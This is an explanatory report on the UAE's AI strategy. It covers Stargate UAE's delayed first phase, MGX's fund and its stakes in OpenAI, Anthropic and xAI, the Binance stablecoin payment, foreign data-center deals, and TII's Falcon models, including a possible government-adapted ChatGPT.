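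Reuters' sources included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, which makes the report stronger than one that relies on a single insider. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review", which doesn't really contradict the report. Reuters couldn't establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how it would affect costs and schedules. Spreading the sites out would make it harder for one attack to disable everything, but each site would need its own defenses and power supply, and it's harder to train one model on chips that are far apart. Distance is much less of a problem when running finished models for customers.

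### Obstacles besides chips

In May 2026 Semafor reported that several things besides chips were delaying the UAE. Paul Bloch, co-founder of the American data storage company DDN, listed chips, suitable data centers, enough power and people with the expertise to install the systems. "It's all of it at once," he said. A G42 executive said separately that the war was discouraging skilled workers from coming to the UAE. The executive's statement is fairly good evidence, because G42 had an incentive to play the problem down.

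Bloch also claimed that a large data center build that cost $100 million five months earlier now probably cost $200 million to $250 million, which he blamed on worldwide competition for resources. DDN sells to G42 and would know what its customers were paying, but this was a supplier's off-the-cuff estimate, and he didn't specify which parts of a build had become more expensive. It would be a mistake to apply the same increase to Stargate UAE, because Reuters still put the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion in September, and the builders had presumably fixed many of their prices before the rise.

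Power is a bigger problem for the full campus than for its first phase. Zanon (2026) estimated in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full capacity could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts would need about 1%. The war also made energy supplies less predictable, and The Next Web warned that even energy-rich states could no longer guarantee cheap power to large users.

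### Is the first phase running?

The promised opening date became more precise during 2025 and then slipped.

| Date of statement | Source | Target for the first 200 MW |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI | 2026 |
| October 2025 | G42 | 2026, with the full gigawatt in about three years |
| December 2025 | Khaldoon Al Mubarak, chief executive of Mubadala | Third quarter of 2026 |
| September 2026 | Khazna | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
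| October 2026 | G42 | 2026, with no specific date |

The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported G42's three-year estimate, which would put completion in late 2028. The National (2025) reported that when Al Mubarak gave his more exact date that December, more than 5,000 people were working on the site and builders had poured over 100,000 cubic meters of concrete. Khazna's later target comes from a Bloomberg report, which the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية carried as *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Khazna said it was still on schedule, but its target meets only OpenAI's original promise, not Al Mubarak's date.

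The war could easily explain a one-quarter delay. Besides deterring workers, it led to blockades of the Strait of Hormuz that held up hardware deliveries, according to DW. But big construction projects often slip by that much in peacetime. A November 17 press release on the trade news site IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described the first 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year". No opening had been announced by early December, so there was little time left to meet OpenAI's deadline.

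OpenAI's models already run on chips inside the UAE. On November 2 Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with the company, including one for a system that helps officials check permit applications against government rules. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a pilot was already handling food imports, using data centers in the country. Those chips could be at Stargate UAE or somewhere else, so the pilot doesn't show whether the site has opened, but it does suggest who some of the first users will be. OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary to bring its models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools.

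There is less to report about the other four gigawatts. More than a year after Warner's scoop, neither Google nor Microsoft had announced a lease on the campus. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, the English version of the Bloomberg report, quotes Khazna as saying it had seen no slowdown in "customer demand or confidence", but Khazna named no new customers. The Stargate name may also disappear. OpenAI has scaled back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad, and the campus has reportedly stopped using the name for its first phase.

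Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that hyperscalers would probably spread their data centers around the world to reduce risk. He said Gulf funds can pay for buildings and electricity, but without long-term commitments from Western companies the projects could become expensive buildings with no servers. OpenAI and Oracle make that unlikely for the first gigawatt. G42 still has to find tenants for the rest of the campus, and now has to persuade them that the buildings will be safe.

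## Does the UAE invest in foreign AI models or build its own?

The UAE does both, but it puts far more money into foreign models. MGX, Abu Dhabi's technology investment company, owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. These stakes have gained a lot of value but give MGX little say over how the models behave. By June 2026, MGX had raised a $49 billion fund to invest in AI. The government's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon models and has full control over them, but they have not been close to the leading models since 2023.

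### How MGX raises and invests its money

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and the company is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Abu Dhabi usually invests its own oil wealth, but for MGX's AI fund it also sought outside money. The investors include regional sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and large institutions, according to Dina's *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (2026). MGX said in a statement that the fund had beaten its $45 billion target and already invested in 14 companies, Reddy reported in the newspaper Aletihad.

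So MGX is now partly a fund manager. Investors in this kind of fund promise money in advance, and the manager collects it as it finds deals, usually taking fees and a share of the profits. This lets Abu Dhabi take bigger stakes than it might want to pay for alone, but it has to share the gains. It's unclear how much of the $49 billion is foreign. MGX says its investors come from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, and "the Gulf" could include other Abu Dhabi state funds.

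MGX usually buys data centers with partners. In September 2024 it founded the AI Infrastructure Partnership with Microsoft and the asset manager BlackRock. The National (2025) reported that the partners plan to invest $30 billion of equity and borrow enough to reach $100 billion. Borrowing on that scale is risky because a 30% fall in the value of the data centers would eliminate the owners' equity. The partnership's first purchase was Aligned Data Centers, an operator in North and Latin America, for about $40 billion including debt.

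MGX has backed three competing AI developers, although investors in start-ups often avoid investing in direct rivals, partly because companies share confidential plans with their shareholders. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, sees this as copying the UAE's own approach as "a neutral, agnostic investor and partner to all". Backing all three also means MGX doesn't have to guess which one will win. The developers could become customers of Abu Dhabi's data centers too, as OpenAI already has at Stargate UAE. But if demand for AI fell, the developers and the data centers would probably all lose value.

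### The Anthropic stake

Warner reported in Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) that MGX had joined Anthropic's $65 billion funding round, which valued the company at $965 billion. She wrote that investors expected all three AI developers MGX had backed to go public that year, xAI as part of SpaceX. MGX's investments gave the UAE more exposure to private AI companies than any other Gulf state. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund had invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Saudi Arabia's Humain had invested in xAI.

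The headline says the UAE increased its stake, but the article doesn't give the amount MGX invested or the percentage it owned. A funding round creates new shares, so an investor can buy some and still end up owning a smaller percentage of the company.

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest listing ever, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that at this price MGX had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake (Varghese, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, 2026).

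To calculate an unrealized gain, an investor multiplies its shares by the market price and subtracts what it paid for them. The reports give neither the number of shares nor the cost, so readers can't check the result. They can work out a few things from it:

- The stake was worth more than $20 billion, because its value includes the cost as well as the gain. That is more than 1% of Anthropic, which CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued at $1.5 trillion.
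- At the $83 offer price the same shares would have been worth about 15% less. So roughly $3 billion of the gain, or more, came from a single day's trading.
- MGX still held the shares. Its eventual profit depends on the price when it sells.

Most of the gain probably came from early purchases. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. That round valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Even $1 billion invested then would have been worth less than $5 billion by the end of the first day's trading. MGX already owned shares before February, and unless it invested far more than Bloomberg expected, those earlier shares must account for much of the remaining gain. The spokesperson attributed the attractive average price to investing across several rounds, but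 each 2026 purchase was at a higher price than the last and would have raised the average.

Warner noted that Anthropic had first ruled out Gulf investors "on national security and moral grounds". It reversed that position in 2025, when Qatar's fund joined a $13 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025).

Five days after Warner's story, Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accused Anthropic of a double standard. His article for The Intercept, an American investigative news site, focused on a policy paper Anthropic published in May. In the paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and warned that the Chinese Communist Party was using it to censor speech and repress dissidents. Anthropic didn't mention there that Abu Dhabi, which Biddle calls "a repressive and authoritarian monarchy",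 owned part of the company.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in a July 2025 memo to staff, which WIRED obtained, that Gulf investments would probably enrich dictators, and said he wasn't happy about it. But he thought that Anthropic needed the capital to stay at the frontier, and that a purely financial stake need not give the investors power over the company.

Amodei's distinction is reasonable, since an investor with a percent or two can't decide what Claude refuses to do. A shareholder may still have influence if the company hopes it will invest again, though Anthropic can now raise money from the public instead. Anthropic defended strict chip export controls in 2025, as The National (2026) noted, while G42 was trying to get chips. MGX invested anyway, which is some evidence that the two sides didn't have to agree on policy. Biddle's complaint about the omission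 is harder to answer, because anyone reading a company's warning about authoritarian AI would want to know that an authoritarian government owned part of the company.

### The Binance payment

MGX has also faced criticism for an investment outside AI. In March 2025 it announced that it would put $2 billion into Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It paid in a stablecoin from World Liberty Financial, a company the Trump family helped found. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, here one dollar.

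MGX could have paid in ordinary dollars. Its use of the tokens mattered because the issuer holds real dollars against them and can keep the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as Binance kept the tokens. World Liberty announced the arrangement in May 2025, two weeks before President Trump attended the unveiling of the AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Wikipedia's article *MGX Fund Management Limited* quotes The New York Times calling the announcement "a public and vivid illustration of the ..." around Trump.

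The White House has denied any conflict of interest, saying that Trump's children manage his assets. That is a weak answer, because the family can profit whoever manages the assets. But the timing alone doesn't prove that the payment affected American chip policy.

### Data centers in France and Asia

MGX is investing in French data centers whose main tenant would be Mistral, France's leading AI developer. In May 2025 it formed a joint venture with Mistral, Nvidia and the French state investment bank Bpifrance to build a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris. In June 2026 Warner reported for Semafor that the partners now planned 3 gigawatts across France and that total investment would reach €7.5 billion ($8.7 billion). The data centers would use cooling systems that need no water, and France's largely nuclear electricity would keep their emissions low.

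The €7.5 billion can't pay for the full 3-gigawatt campus in France. It comes to about $2.9 billion per gigawatt, while Reuters put the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. The French sum may leave out the chips or cover only the early stages. The partners said only that the campus might "eventually" reach 3 gigawatts, according to The National (2026). Warner wrote that MGX was doubling its investment, but according to the partners' statement, the consortium and its partners were doubling theirs, so MGX's own contribution could have grown by more or less than that.

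According to the same article, G42's subsidiary Core42 would more than triple its computing capacity in Buffalo, New York, to 60 megawatts. Warner saw this as a sign that Abu Dhabi wanted to be an AI player abroad "as much, if not more, than at home". MGX's purchases fit that view.

By September, MGX was looking to invest in Asia-Pacific data centers through the AI Infrastructure Partnership. The partnership and the Australian investor IFM were in exclusive talks to buy Stack Infrastructure's data centers in Australia, Japan and Malaysia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Warner's *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* (2026). The portfolio could be worth up to $25 billion. In June, people familiar with the situation thought it might sell for more than $30 billion, according to The Star's *BlackRock-backed AIP eyes Stack data centres* (2026). MGX would own only part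 of the sites because the partnership has other investors.

MGX had also explored buying DayOne, a Singapore company, outright. Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX weighs buyout of DayOne in Singapore* cited a Reuters report based on three confidential sources, and MGX declined to comment. DayOne is affiliated with GDS Holdings, a Chinese data center operator. Owning it might have been awkward for MGX because G42, which co-founded MGX, had spent years convincing Washington that it had cut its own Chinese ties.

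### Sam Altman's canceled visit

On June 12, 2026, Warner broke the news in Semafor's *Sam Altman calls off Abu Dhabi visit* that OpenAI's chief executive had cancelled a trip planned for that weekend. He was due to meet executives from MGX, Mubadala, G42 and the state oil company ADNOC. One person with direct knowledge told her about the cancellation, and two described the planned meetings. MGX had co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March, so the cancellation could have looked like a sign of trouble.

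Warner wrote that it was unclear why Altman had canceled, but mentioned uncertainty about the Iran war and OpenAI's preparations for a stock market listing, which had become public that week. On June 12 OpenAI also canceled Altman's June 14 and 15 visit to South Korea because of the birth of his child, according to 유 (2026), in *Sam Altman's Korea Visit Canceled*. The Korean report doesn't mention Abu Dhabi, but the dates are so close that the birth probably explains both cancellations.

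### What has TII achieved with Falcon?

Warner covered Falcon's open release for The National in 2023, but none of the 18 headlines on her Semafor page in June 2026 mentioned it. TII's own papers and announcements are the main sources on the later Falcon models.

| Model | Released | Largest version | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | May 2023 | 40 billion parameters | 1 trillion tokens |
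| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion |
| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 14 trillion for the main training run |
| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | 34 billion | Up to 18 trillion |
| Falcon-H1R | January 2026 | 7 billion | Extra reasoning training for a Falcon-H1 model |

Falcon 40B learned mostly from web pages that TII had carefully filtered. In mid-2023 it led a ranking of open models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, partly because a scoring problem had understated the result of Meta's Llama on one test. Meta released the stronger Llama 2 that July.

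After Falcon 180B, TII turned to smaller models and trained them on much more text. Small models are cheaper to run, and some fit on a laptop or phone. For Falcon 3, TII did one large training run for a model with 7 billion parameters, then added layers to it to make the 10-billion version and trimmed it to make smaller ones.

Falcon-H1 is more original. Most language models rely on attention, in which the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. This helps it find an exact detail, such as a name on the first page of a contract. But doubling the length of the text requires about four times as many comparisons and also uses more memory.

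A state-space layer instead keeps a running summary of fixed size. In simplified form, the update at each token is:

*new summary = A × old summary + B × new token*

A controls how much of the old summary the model keeps, and B controls how much of the new token it adds. In Falcon-H1 both can change with the text, so the model can keep an important word and let a less useful one drop out of the summary gradually. Processing twice as much text takes only about twice as much computation, but the summary can lose exact details.

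Falcon-H1 runs attention and a state-space component side by side in each block, whereas some hybrid models alternate between layers of each. Both components process the same input, and the block combines their results. TII gave the state-space component about twice as much capacity as attention because it found in experiments that a small amount of attention was enough. The design is especially useful for long documents, and the larger Falcon-H1 models can handle up to about 256,000 tokens.

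The Falcon-H1 license lets people use, change and redistribute the models for free, including in commercial products, if they credit TII and follow its acceptable use policy. The policy's limits on use mean the license doesn't meet the usual definition of open source, so "open weights" is more accurate. TII published part of Falcon 40B's web data but hasn't released the full training data for Falcon-H1, so outsiders can test how the model answers questions about Emirati politics but can't inspect all the data it was trained on.

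TII compared the largest Falcon-H1 model with open models from Meta and Alibaba that had up to about 70 billion parameters, and reported similar or better results on many tests. The model was impressive for its size in 2025, but it never matched the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Albergotti wrote in February 2026 that only the United States and China could build models at that level.

Differences in spending explain much of the gap. Training Falcon 180B took about 7 million graphics-processor hours, which would cost $14 million at an assumed $2 an hour, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Warner reported that Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing in 2026, or about $14 million every eight hours. In February 2024, TII announced the Falcon Foundation, a nonprofit to support open models, with $300 million in funding, while MGX's fund is more than 160 times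 as large.

### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

OpenAI may now take over some of the work Falcon could have done. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, to which Warner contributed, that OpenAI and G42 were adapting ChatGPT for the UAE. OpenAI officials told him the new version was for the country's government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict what it says. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is much weaker evidence than the officials' statement, and the details were still unsettled.

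OpenAI can fine-tune an existing model for this instead of training a new one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on selected examples, and it costs a small fraction of the original training. The results are not fully predictable, and users sometimes find ways around the restrictions.

The public in the UAE would still get the ordinary ChatGPT, with changes where local law bans certain content. OpenAI said it planned to tell users when a legal restriction affected an answer. This matters because people who know something is missing can look for it elsewhere. A government model that had learned a political line might present the official view as neutral.

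Albergotti thinks governments will find AI harder to control than social media, partly because people can run open models on their own phones. Falcon is one of those models, so someone could download it and remove any restrictions TII trained into it, although the license might forbid some uses of the modified model.

For years, a major reason to build Emirati models was to have AI that worked well in Arabic and reflected local values. If OpenAI can adapt ChatGPT to do both, most officials will probably prefer it, because its underlying model is much stronger. The best remaining argument for Falcon is that nobody abroad can switch off a model whose weights are on Emirati computers, whereas OpenAI or the US government could cut off access to ChatGPT. This independence matters most for the military and the intelligence services.

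The UAE can also adapt foreign models with open weights. In September 2025, Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Adapting a foreign model is cheaper than training one, though the US government may object to Chinese models in sensitive systems. Falcon gives the UAE a team that can train a model from scratch and a fallback if relations with its suppliers deteriorate, but officials used to ChatGPT would notice a drop in quality if they had to switch.
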